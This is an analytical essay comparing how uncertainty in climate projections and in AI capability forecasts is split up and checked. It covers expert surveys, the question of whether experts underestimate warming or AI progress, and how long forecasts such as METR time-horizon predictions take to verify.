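- **Natural variability.** They drew a smooth curve through each simulated temperature record and measured how far individual years strayed from it.
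- **Model differences.** They compared the smooth curves of different models under the same scenario, giving more weight to models that had matched the warming up to 2000.
- **Scenario differences.** They averaged the models within each scenario and compared the three averages.

If the three sources are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = natural variability + model differences + scenario differences

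Natural variability in global temperature was about 0.12°C for a single year and 0.05°C for a ten-year average, however far ahead the projection went. The scenarios, which start in 2000, gave almost identical temperatures until around 2025 because emissions take time to affect the climate, and they account for very little of the uncertainty in roughly the first 30 years. Using newer models, Lehner and colleagues also found that natural variability matters most at first, model differences dominate the rest of the first half of this century, and scenario differences dominate from about 2050.

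Hawkins and Sutton estimate that the uncertainty from natural variability is about 10% of the warming projected 40 years ahead. Projected warming at 20 years is about half as large, so the same variability is about 20% of it. For model differences at 20 years, they cite an estimate of about 40%, similar to their own. Variance is proportional to the square of these figures, so by a rough calculation natural variability accounts for about a fifth of the combined variance (0.2² against 0.4²) and model differences for the rest.

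Natural variability matters more in any one place than in the global average. The table, based on figures by Lehner and colleagues, shows the shares of uncertainty for local ten-year temperatures in the CMIP6 models, averaged over the whole map.

| Decade | Natural variability | Model differences | Scenario differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
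| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

These shares depend on which models scientists include. In the previous generation of models, scenarios accounted for 31%, 65% and 74% in the same decades. One reason for the difference is that the older scenarios began to diverge in 2005 and the newer ones only in 2014. Another is that the newer models differ more from one another, partly because some of them are too sensitive.

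The method also makes errors. Lehner and colleagues tested it on many simulations by a single model, which differed only in their starting conditions, and treated them as if they came from different models. The method should therefore have found no model differences. For global temperature, it wrongly attributed about 10% of the uncertainty to model differences around 2020, and less than 5% by 2040. For the British Isles, the error reached 10% to 50%, depending on the model.

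More fundamentally, the method measures how far projections differ from one another, not how far they are from the truth. If every model left out the same process, they could agree and still be wrong. Hawkins and Sutton describe their estimates as a likely lower limit on the uncertainty.

### The equivalent parts of an AI forecast

| Part | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Emissions of greenhouse gases and aerosols | Investment, supply of chips and power, regulation, pauses |
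| Model | How much the Earth warms for a given forcing | How much capability rises for a given increase in compute |
| Short-term variability | El Niño and other natural swings | Release dates and test noise |

The choice of scenario affects AI forecasts much sooner than climate projections. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air over decades, and one year's emissions raise the concentration by less than 1%. An AI company that doubles its budget can double the compute for its next model. A pause also takes effect at once. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, a six-week delay would reduce the gain by less than 2 points, and a year's pause by every developer would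 reduce it by 14.

Release dates produce swings of a similar size. In November 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, 6.9 points above its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's public models had gained 4.7 points between June and August. At that pace, 6.9 points is about three months of progress, so a forecast's grade can depend on whether unreleased models count.

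It is often hard to tell which of the three parts a change belongs to. For example, Cotra and Denain found that the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss had sped up sevenfold. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the research from those years then reached its models all at once. The post cites a remark by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that a model from around March 2026 represented two years of research. If this explanation is right, much of the apparent acceleration is delayed progress, and forecasters should not extend the new rate. gw doesn't claim to be certain, and 13 models are too few to settle the question.

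### When a wrong growth rate outweighs noise

A simple example shows how the shares could change in AI. Suppose a forecaster predicts an index that rises by about 14 points a year. A release five months early or late moves the index by almost 6 points, so suppose the noise is 6 points at every forecast horizon. Suppose also that the typical error in the growth rate is 4 points a year, which is half the difference between the 14 points a year that leading models have gained recently and the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models have gained.

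An error in the growth rate builds up every year, so its variance increases with the square of the time:

total variance = 6² + (4 × years)²

| Years ahead | Variance from noise | Variance from growth rate | Share from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 1 | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 2 | 36 | 64 | 36% |
| 3 | 36 | 144 | 20% |
| 5 | 36 | 400 | 8% |

In this example, the growth-rate error equals the noise after 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 years and exceeds it after that. The result of a one-year forecast therefore depends mostly on luck with release dates and tests.

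The same formula gives a much later date for climate. An uncertainty of 40% at 20 years is a 90% range, so the typical error is about 24%, or about 0.05°C per decade if the world warms by 0.2°C per decade. Natural variability in single years is 0.12°C, which exceeds this error for about 25 years. For ten-year averages, natural variability is only 0.05°C, and the two are equal after about ten years.

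The example leaves out the scenario. To include it, the forecaster has to put a probability on each path, which climate scientists avoid doing. A one-in-four chance of losing 14 points to a year's pause would add a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 × 14², or about 37, which is as much as all the noise.

### Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Epoch AI's projection starts from the inputs, as a climate projection does. Alongside the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute, Epoch AI expects installed chip capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year and frontier AI's power demand to grow 2.1-fold. Developers' datasets have recently grown 2.7-fold a year.

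A forecaster can check whether these rates are compatible. A frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips while under way. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and capacity 2.3-fold, that share nearly doubles every year and reaches 100% after about five and a half years. The trend in training compute could therefore last until 2030, but not much longer unless runs take more time or chip production speeds up.

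Epoch AI names three credible reasons why progress could leave this path:

- Investors lose confidence, or governments regulate tightly.
- Supplies of chips or energy run short.
- The way developers build AI changes, for example because AI automates much of the research.

The first two are changes of scenario. The third also changes the relation between compute and capability, so it is partly a change to the model. The main projection follows a single path, so it cannot show how much of the uncertainty comes from the inputs.

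### What the AI 2027 scenario got wrong

*AI 2027* also describes one path in detail. Because it predicts both inputs and results, its creators' grading of it makes it possible to partly separate the scenario from model error. Computing power had mostly grown on schedule, so most of the shortfall in 2025 came from overestimating the effect of that growth, which is a model error. The group later allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which was a change of scenario.

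Comparing an AI forecast with results is not enough to tell whether its inputs or its model were wrong. Naam calculates that the original scenario's 80% time horizon was 111 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 114 times as long as Google's. Wrong inputs, a wrong model, or the difference between tidy test tasks and messy real ones could have caused such a gap.

### A survey that splits the variance

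The nearest equivalent to the climate method comes from a survey of economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and members of the public that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast economic growth and other quantities for 2030 and 2050. They also said what they would expect under slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and how likely each was. The organisers then split the total variance of the experts' answers into components.

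| Experts' forecast | Differences between AI scenarios | Disagreement between experts | Each expert's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, 2030 | 5% | 16% | 79% |
| Economic growth, 2050 | 5% | 26% | 69% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 2% | 14% | 84% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 4% | 52% | 45% |

Disagreement between experts corresponds to differences between climate models, and both grow with the forecast horizon. The scenarios make little difference even in 2050, although they accounted for 89% of the variance in the organisers' own invented example.

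The real share is small partly because the median expert gave rapid progress only a 10% chance, and partly because rapid progress raised the growth the experts expected in 2030 by only about one percentage point, from roughly 2.5% to 3.5%. The scenario variance is therefore about 0.1 × 0.9 × 1², or 0.09. The total variance was about 2.25, so the share is 4%, close to the 5% in the table. Even if rapid progress had a 50% chance, the share would be only about 10%.

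The probabilities are also uncertain. A separate panel of AI experts answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026, and its median expert gave rapid progress a 20% probability. The two groups had different mixes of professions and answered at partly different times.

This study also applies the split to a later step, in which the scenarios describe AI progress and the outcomes are economic effects. In a capability forecast, AI progress is the outcome, so the scenarios would have to describe money, chips and policy.

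### Rescoring an AI forecast

When Hausfather and colleagues regraded old climate projections, they divided each model's warming by its forcing to get an implied TCR. An AI forecaster could divide the change in capability by the change in effective compute:

implied gain = change in index ÷ number of tenfold increases in effective compute

Suppose a forecaster predicted that the index would rise 20 points in two years, assuming that training compute would grow 20-fold and that better methods would make it five times as efficient. Effective compute would then grow 100-fold, which is two tenfold increases, so the forecaster's model gives 10 points per tenfold increase. If compute grows only fivefold but the index rises 25 points, the model's grade depends on how much the methods improved.

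| Gain from better methods over two years | Growth in effective compute | Implied gain for each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 14.7 points |
| 36-fold | 180-fold | 11.1 points |
| 100-fold | 500-fold | 9.3 points |

The forecaster's model appears much too pessimistic in the first row, nearly right in the second, and a little too optimistic in the third.

The 36-fold figure corresponds to a 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Combined with 4.5-fold annual growth in compute, this makes effective compute grow 27-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for slightly more than half of that growth.

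Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives methods an even larger role. According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that training compute is now a much weaker indicator of a model's ability than the model's loss is. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations.

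Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. If so, dividing by training compute alone would fail for the same reason the climate correction failed for Hansen's Scenario C. Capability would keep rising while training compute hardly changed, so the implied gain would approach infinity.

### Why better methods are a poor input

The gain from better methods is hard to measure independently. Researchers usually estimate it by asking how much less compute a new model needs to match an older one, so the estimate already contains the improvement in capability. In the example above, a forecaster who trusted the figure of 10 points per tenfold increase in effective compute would reason that a 25-point rise requires 2.5 such increases, or 316-fold growth. Compute grew fivefold, so the forecaster would conclude that methods improved 63-fold. Testing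 the forecast with that estimate would give 10 points per tenfold increase whatever the actual rise, so the forecast would always pass.

Comparing large and small models built with the same methods reduces this problem, because it isolates the effect of compute. But outsiders often don't know how much compute a model used. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says people tend to overestimate the compute used for the company's models. An analyst who assumes four times the actual compute will credit the methods with only a quarter of their real gain.

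The gain can also depend on the size of the model. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented figures. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. At 10 points for each tenfold increase, using the wrong figure would shift the corrected forecast by 5.6 points. Davidson expects the error to be small for AI companies that measure their progress every few months, because the scale changes little between measurements. A forecaster regrading a five-year-old prediction would need the whole series of measurements, which the companies keep private.

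The main difficulty is feedback, because AI capabilities affect the inputs that produce them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning as well as for training. AI systems also now help to find better methods, so a model that is more capable than expected speeds up improvements in methods and earns revenue that pays for more chips.

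The climate method assumes that its three sources of uncertainty do not interact. Lehner and colleagues note that this is not strictly true, but allowing for interactions gives similar results. In AI the interactions could be large. Suppose errors in the inputs would shift a forecast by 3 points a year and errors in the model by 4. The typical error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points, if the two are independent, and 7 points if they always shift the forecast in the same direction. The variance rises from 25 to 49, and about half of that 49 cannot be attributed to either source alone.

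Climate has weaker loops of this kind, such as carbon released by thawing permafrost, but most emissions come from human activity.

### Could loss replace effective compute?

A forecaster could try to avoid these problems by using pretraining loss as the corrected input. Loss reflects both better pretraining methods and more compute, so the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the two separately. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

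After reinforcement learning, loss and capability are much less closely related. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower. Radar Digital also reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen faster since early 2026, without a matching acceleration in their capabilities. A forecast corrected for loss would have been too low for the first reasoning models and might be too high now.

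Rescoring would work better if developers measured the gain from new methods before testing what the new models can do. Some developers, including Beam's, already measure this gain on small training runs to choose between methods. If they published the results, outsiders could use them as the input for pretraining, though they would still need a separate measurement for reinforcement learning.

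## Do experts underestimate both warming and AI progress?

Experts have underestimated some effects of warming and some kinds of AI progress, but neither record shows a general tendency to underestimate. Early projections of global temperature were too high about as often as they were too low, while several projections of sea level rise and Arctic sea ice loss were too low. Forecasters have mostly expected AI test scores to rise more slowly than they did, but researchers and company leaders have often promised human-level machines and driverless cars by dates that proved far too early.

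### The least-drama argument

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that scientists "err on the side of least drama", which means demanding more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one. This is the opposite of the alarmism that critics of climate science often accuse researchers of. The paper draws on a review of earlier checks of IPCC projections and on interviews with scientists who had worked on the ozone layer and Antarctic ice.

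Brysse and colleagues trace this partly to scientific norms of restraint and distrust of emotion, which make a frightening result feel unscientific. They see the same reaction in the 1980s dispute over the extinction of the dinosaurs. Some geologists resisted the idea of a giant meteorite partly because it was so dramatic, though no industry or political party had a stake in the answer.

Fear of false alarms also makes scientists more cautious. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. Their chemistry was sound, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Conservative newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said it would wait for the complete story before issuing another press release. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable attack on scientists for not being dramatic enough.

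Consensus procedures can have a similar effect. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers had seen parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models simulated. The IPCC had no agreed way to estimate how much the flow of ice into the sea would speed up, so it assumed that the flow would stay roughly constant and projected 18 to 59 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. Soon afterwards, some individual scientists published estimates as high as two metres.

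### Arctic sea ice

Arctic sea ice once looked like the clearest case of underestimation. Stroeve, Holland and colleagues (2007), in *Arctic sea ice decline*, found that September ice had shrunk by 7.8% per decade between 1953 and 2006. The climate models prepared for the IPCC's 2007 report showed an average loss of 2.5% per decade, and no simulation matched the observed loss. The ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the models' average. Stroeve and colleagues warned that chance had contributed, since unusual winds between 1989 and 1995 had pushed much of the thick, old ice into the Atlantic.

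Chance now looks more important than it did to Brysse and colleagues, who wrote just after record lows in 2007 and 2012, when the models' error looked largest. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, found no statistically significant decline in September ice since 2005. The remaining trend was four to five times smaller than the fastest earlier 20-year trend. A pause like this had a nearly 20% chance of occurring in the climate models they examined. Natural swings can also speed up the loss, and several recent studies suggest that they caused at least half of the steep decline of the 2000s.

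The models may still have underestimated the loss of Arctic sea ice. The National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports a 2026 minimum of 4.60 million square kilometres and says the last 20 years have had the 20 lowest minimums on record. Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) reports that the typical minimum is now 34% below the average of the early 1980s. That is a loss of about 8% per decade, compared with 4.3% in the models for 1979 to 2006. The true gap is probably smaller, because the simulated loss was speeding up towards the end of that period.

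The pause in Arctic sea-ice decline has already ended in winter. *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* (Chan, Silvano and Josey, 2026) reports that two very low winters made the 20-year decline statistically significant again.

### Sea level

The IPCC's 2001 report projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year. Brysse and colleagues compare this with the 3.3 millimetres a year that satellites measured between 1993 and 2006.

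An earlier IPCC report did much better. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a check of the 1996 report, which projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over 30 years, against an actual rise of 9. The report underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, but its total was only about 1 centimetre too low, so its estimates of the other contributions must together have been about 1 centimetre too high. Part of its success therefore came from errors that cancelled, as with some of the temperature projections of the 1970s.

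In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that more recent regional projections, which start in 2007, agreed with satellite measurements over 96% of the ocean's area but were too high in some regions and too low in others. They tended to overestimate the part of the rise that comes from added water, mainly from melting ice on land. In the 1990s, scientists had underestimated the ice sheets' share of that water.

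### Caution or missing physics?

Gavin Schmidt rejects the least-drama argument. In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), he calls the evidence for it "weak tea". He thinks cases such as the Antarctic ice sheet show that scientists prefer what they can calculate to what they can only describe. He adds that plenty of scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions, such as a 2008 forecast of imminent global cooling.

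A fellow scientist who signed as "stefan" disagreed in the comments. Stefan wrote that dramatic predictions are exceptions because colleagues ridicule those who make them, and that a text many authors must agree on tends towards the lowest common denominator.

Temperature projections help to decide between these explanations. If scientists avoided drama in general, these projections should also be too low, since warming is the field's central alarming claim. The review of 17 early projections found no such bias. *Rahmstorf et al. Validate IPCC Temperature Projections, Find Sea Level Rise Underestimated* (dana1981, 2012) summarises a single study that found the same contrast. The errors are largest where the models handled the physics badly, which fits Schmidt's explanation better.

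The IPCC's procedures may still be partly to blame, because the panel had to decide how to treat ice flow it couldn't calculate, and it chose the least alarming option.

### The Metaculus tournament

The most direct test for bias in AI forecasts comes from a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) took the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023 and checked where each outcome fell within the range the crowd had forecast. If a crowd has no bias, about half the outcomes should fall above its median and a tenth above its 90th percentile.

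Taken together, the 69 outcomes fitted that pattern. Differences appeared only when Prieto separated the types of question.

| Type of question | Example | Crowd's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too low |
| Computing | Total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
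| Economics | Stock-market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

Prieto doubts that all of these quantities are very informative about AI. Most of the top supercomputers run numerical simulations, and the number of papers published in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after.

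Forecasters have not always underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated progress. The evidence of underestimation comes mainly from later years, when language models improved quickly.

### Forecasts that dated within weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports expert forecasts of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on December 20, 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon afterwards.

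The forecast was off by less than it sounds. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems. On such a short test, solving a few more problems can make a forecast look wrong by years.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. About seven weeks later, in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

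Part of Cotra's reason was the strong result of Claude Opus 4.6. She also argued that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can split up a month of programming, but they can't usefully share an hour of debugging. An AI system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might therefore keep a much longer project going, with some copies managing others. She doubts this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

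Her revision may have gone too far. METR found in its November update that the best models could finish tasks of about a working week. If that means a horizon of roughly 40 hours, it is 1.7 times her first forecast and matches the 80th percentile she gave in January, while her second forecast is at least 2.5 times as long as that horizon. The comparison is loose because METR had nearly run out of hard tasks by February and has since changed the test, and because the year isn't over.

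### Why forecasts of test scores come out low

Skilled forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. This works well for elections and wars, but it gives a low probability to anything a machine has not done before, such as winning an olympiad gold medal, which forecasters had to predict in the 2022 tournament.

People also tend to extrapolate linearly. For example, if a time horizon has been doubling every four months and is now 5 hours, it was about 0.6 hours a year ago. A forecaster who adds the same gain again would expect 9.4 hours next year, but continued doubling would bring it to 40 hours.

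Outdated starting figures add to the underestimate, as they did for revenue in the 2025 survey. Secrecy does too, because public scores lag behind the unreleased models that companies are already testing, by about three months in Anthropic's case. A forecaster who starts from public scores is therefore partly predicting progress that has already happened.

None of these explanations accounts for every miss. Cotra extrapolated an exponential trend, but her forecast was still too low because the doubling time had shortened. OpenAI's researchers didn't foresee the Navier–Stokes proof, even with inside knowledge.

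### Promises that came too early

Early AI researchers, by contrast, overestimated progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Predictions about driverless cars also missed their dates. In 2016 Ford announced it would have fully autonomous cars carrying passengers in 2021, but Argo AI, the company it backed to develop them, closed in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year. In 2020 Musk also expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.

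Most of these promises concerned whole jobs in the real world, where rare failures matter. A car that handles 99% of journeys safely still needs a driver. The company leaders also had products to sell and investors to attract, whereas Metaculus offered prizes for accuracy. But some leaders' dates are not far off, as with Demis Hassabis's remark about a Millennium Prize problem.

Whether experts' forecasts are too low or too high depends at least as much on what is being measured as on which experts are asked. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern about technology.

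### Does one explanation cover both fields?

The least-drama argument doesn't explain low AI forecasts very well. Tournament forecasters have no joint text to agree on, and those who hope to win a prize have a reason to report what they really expect. Outdated information doesn't explain the errors in the sea-ice models, whose developers knew how much ice there was.

The two fields do share a narrower problem: forecasters leave out what they can't calculate. In 2007, the IPCC left out faster ice flow. In 2021, forecasters predicting scores on the MATH benchmark couldn't include the training methods Google used a year later.

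In AI, such omissions usually make a forecast too low, because developers keep the new methods that work and drop the rest. In climate science, they can make it too high or too low, as they did in the models of the 1970s. This may be why underestimation is common for AI test scores and absent for global temperature, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Should forecasters correct for the bias?

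Sea ice shows how correcting for underestimation can overshoot. The models of 2007 put the first nearly ice-free September somewhere between 2050 and well after 2100. Actual ice loss was about 30 years ahead of the models' average, so a forecaster who made the earliest date 30 years sooner would have chosen 2020. Wieslaw Maslowski and Peter Wadhams predicted that an ice-free summer would come before 2020. "Ice-free" means less than 1 million square kilometres, and in 2026 there was more than four times that much. England and colleagues describe such predictions as overly alarmist in hindsight, and Schmidt says they merely extended a curve without any physical basis.

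A simple correction would hardly have helped in AI either. On the four benchmarks in the 2025 survey that used percentages, the median forecasts missed by 10.1 points on average. Adding 10 points to every forecast would have reduced the average miss only to 9.8. It would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but made the other two worse.

Forecasters who adjust to each new result can also revise their predictions in both directions. The *AI 2027* scenario had AI automating programming in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later moved his median date to late 2029. In early 2026 the group reported that he had moved it up to mid-2028, after METR updated its tasks and tested new models.

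A forecaster can allow for missing processes without moving the central estimate. The IPCC considered presenting its 2007 sea-level range as a probable lower bound, which would have warned readers that faster ice flow could raise sea level further. An AI forecaster can also state that a figure assumes no new training method, and extend the upper end of the range further than the lower.

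## How soon can each kind of forecast be checked?

Forecasters can check a one-year forecast of AI capability within a year, and sometimes within weeks. Climate scientists need more than a decade of temperature data to detect warming of 0.2°C per decade, and nearly three decades to tell that rate apart from 0.25°C per decade.

Forecasts of AI in 2040 or 2050 take as long to check as climate projections do. Forecasters' accuracy over one or two years is weak evidence about whether their long-range forecasts are right.

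### Why a warming trend takes years to detect

At 0.2°C per decade, the world warms by 0.02°C a year. El Niño and other natural influences typically move a single year's temperature by about 0.1°C up or down, equal to five years of warming. With these figures, about 44% of years will be cooler than the year before, and 8% will be cooler than the year a decade earlier.

Fitting a straight line to the whole record reduces the effect of these swings. If each year's swing is independent of the last, the typical error of the fitted trend is:

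error of trend = σ × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n))

Here σ is the typical yearly swing and n is the number of years. Doubling the length of the record divides the error by about 2.8. Extra years average out the swings and also move the ends of the line further apart, so one unusual year tilts it less.

With a true trend of 0.2°C per decade and yearly swings of 0.1°C, the formula gives:

| Length of record | Typical error, °C per decade | Range containing 95% of fitted trends, °C per decade |
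|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.32 | −0.43 to 0.83 |
| 10 years | 0.11 | −0.02 to 0.42 |
| 15 years | 0.06 | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| 20 years | 0.04 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| 30 years | 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.24 |

Li, Thompson and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Lead Time Required for a Linear Trend to Emerge*, turn this calculation around to find how many years a trend needs before it becomes statistically significant:

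years needed ≈ 3.6 × (σ ÷ b)^(2/3)

In this example, b is the trend per year and σ ÷ b is 5, so the wait is about 10.5 years. The full formula, which is more accurate for short records, gives 12 years. It also allows for persistence, the tendency of warm years to follow warm years. If the swings in successive years have a correlation of 0.5, the wait rises to 18 years.

Checking a projection takes longer than detecting warming. Suppose a model projected 0.25°C per decade and the true rate is 0.20°C. Detecting the difference of 0.05°C per decade takes about 27 years, or about 41 with the same persistence. This is one reason Hansen's 1988 model and the IPCC's 1990 projection can both count as consistent with observations despite their very different climate sensitivities.

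Researchers can shorten the wait by subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record, as Foster and Rahmstorf did. If this halves the yearly swings, the wait falls from 27 years to 17. The result then depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### When local warming stands out

In *Time of emergence of climate signals*, Hawkins and Sutton (2012) divide the warming so far by the typical yearly swing. They define the time of emergence as the first year in which this ratio passes a chosen threshold, such as 1 or 2. In the global example above, the ratio passes 1 after five years and 2 after ten.

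They use a ratio because crops, ecosystems and societies are adapted to the usual range of local weather. A change of 1°C may matter more where temperatures hardly vary than where they already swing by several degrees. In *Observed emergence of the climate change signal*, Hawkins, Frame and colleagues (2020) also consider a change's size relative to local variability more relevant than its absolute size for many of the effects people must adapt to.

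Hawkins and Sutton used 15 climate models to estimate the time of emergence, the year when local warming exceeds twice the typical year-to-year variation in temperature. They measured warming from the 1986 to 2005 average and assumed a medium emissions path. The median estimate is before 2030 for many tropical regions and after 2060 for many places outside the tropics, mainly because temperatures there vary more from year to year.

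The models also disagree about the date by at least 30 years in each of the three regions the researchers examined closely, and by as much as 60 in some cases. Differences in projected warming explain only part of this. In some regions, natural swings are three times as large in one model as in another, so two models that agree on the warming could still disagree on when it will stand out.

How soon a forecast can be checked also depends on the test. Li and colleagues analysed simulated winter warming near London from 1970 onward. Winter temperatures there typically swing by about 0.6°C from year to year. The warming trend becomes statistically significant after 41 years, but the warming takes 74 years to reach twice the size of a typical swing. The trend can be detected sooner because the significance test uses every winter in the record.

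### A forecast that nearly came true in 18 days

The panel of experts that had forecast the Millennium Prize problems also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among the experts, 3.5 among the superforecasters and 3 among the public.

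On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The experts had expected an increase of 1.9 hours over about eight months, and 1.6 hours of that increase appeared within 18 days. METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks, so METR was probably testing the model while panel members were answering.

The forecast was low compared with recent trends. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have had to double about every seven months, which is close to the long-run rate. If it had doubled every 131 days, METR's estimate for models since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours. Those rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

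METR has since switched to a new set of tasks, so its later results are not directly comparable with the panel's starting figure. Two rough calculations suggest that the medians were too low. The first assumes that the best models now have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, or about 8 hours. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon was at most a fifth of the 50% horizon. Naam estimates 26.7 hours for September 1 from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but presents that figure as an example of how far such extrapolations exceed performance on real work. The two estimates differ more than threefold, so the size of the panel's error is still unclear.

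The panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. An eight-hour horizon is 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, which would take less than ten months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. The forecast sets a stricter standard than an eight-hour horizon because it includes longer tasks, but forecasters may learn within a year or two whether 2030 was far too late.

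### Measurement error in months of progress

AI measurements are noisy too, but the trend is much larger relative to the noise. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered equals 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress, while a typical natural swing in global temperature equals five years of warming.

A forecast that comes close on a single time horizon is therefore weak evidence of skill. The 3.1-hour result was within 10% of the experts' median forecast, but METR's March correction had moved some 50% horizons by up to 20%. An error by a factor of five would be much more informative.

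Checking may also become slower as AI improves. Timing people on a month-long task takes at least a month, and researchers need to time several people to get a reliable average. In March 2026, Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could create enough hard tasks to measure the best systems through the end of the year. METR published longer tasks in November, but Kinniment and colleagues said capabilities were getting harder to measure.

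### What forecasters learn from quick results

Quick results let forecasters correct specific mistakes. After one year, Steinhardt could compare his reasons with what had happened, and after seven weeks, Cotra could revise her forecast. A climate modeller who published a projection at 35 might be close to retirement before anyone could use the temperature record to distinguish it from a similar one.

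Forecasters can also overreact to a single result. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt calculated that the time horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. After GPT-5's result, this looked like only a moderate speed-up. Six months later, Cotra more than quadrupled her forecast for the end of 2026 because of Claude Opus 4.6. Each judgment relied heavily on one new model, much as if a climate scientist had revised an estimate of the long-term warming rate after one El Niño.

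A forecast that holds for one year can also mislead about the next. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the longest at the time. Another forum user replied that this was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. No model did, but by May 2026 Mythos Preview had reached more than seven times GPT-5's figure. METR had changed some of its tasks in between, however.

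### Many questions, few independent tests

A forecaster can answer dozens of AI questions in a year, but a few model releases may decide most of the answers. Between February 3 and May 8, 2026, METR added results on only six dates, all for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. One strong model can raise the best scores in mathematics, programming and science at once, and increase its developer's revenue.

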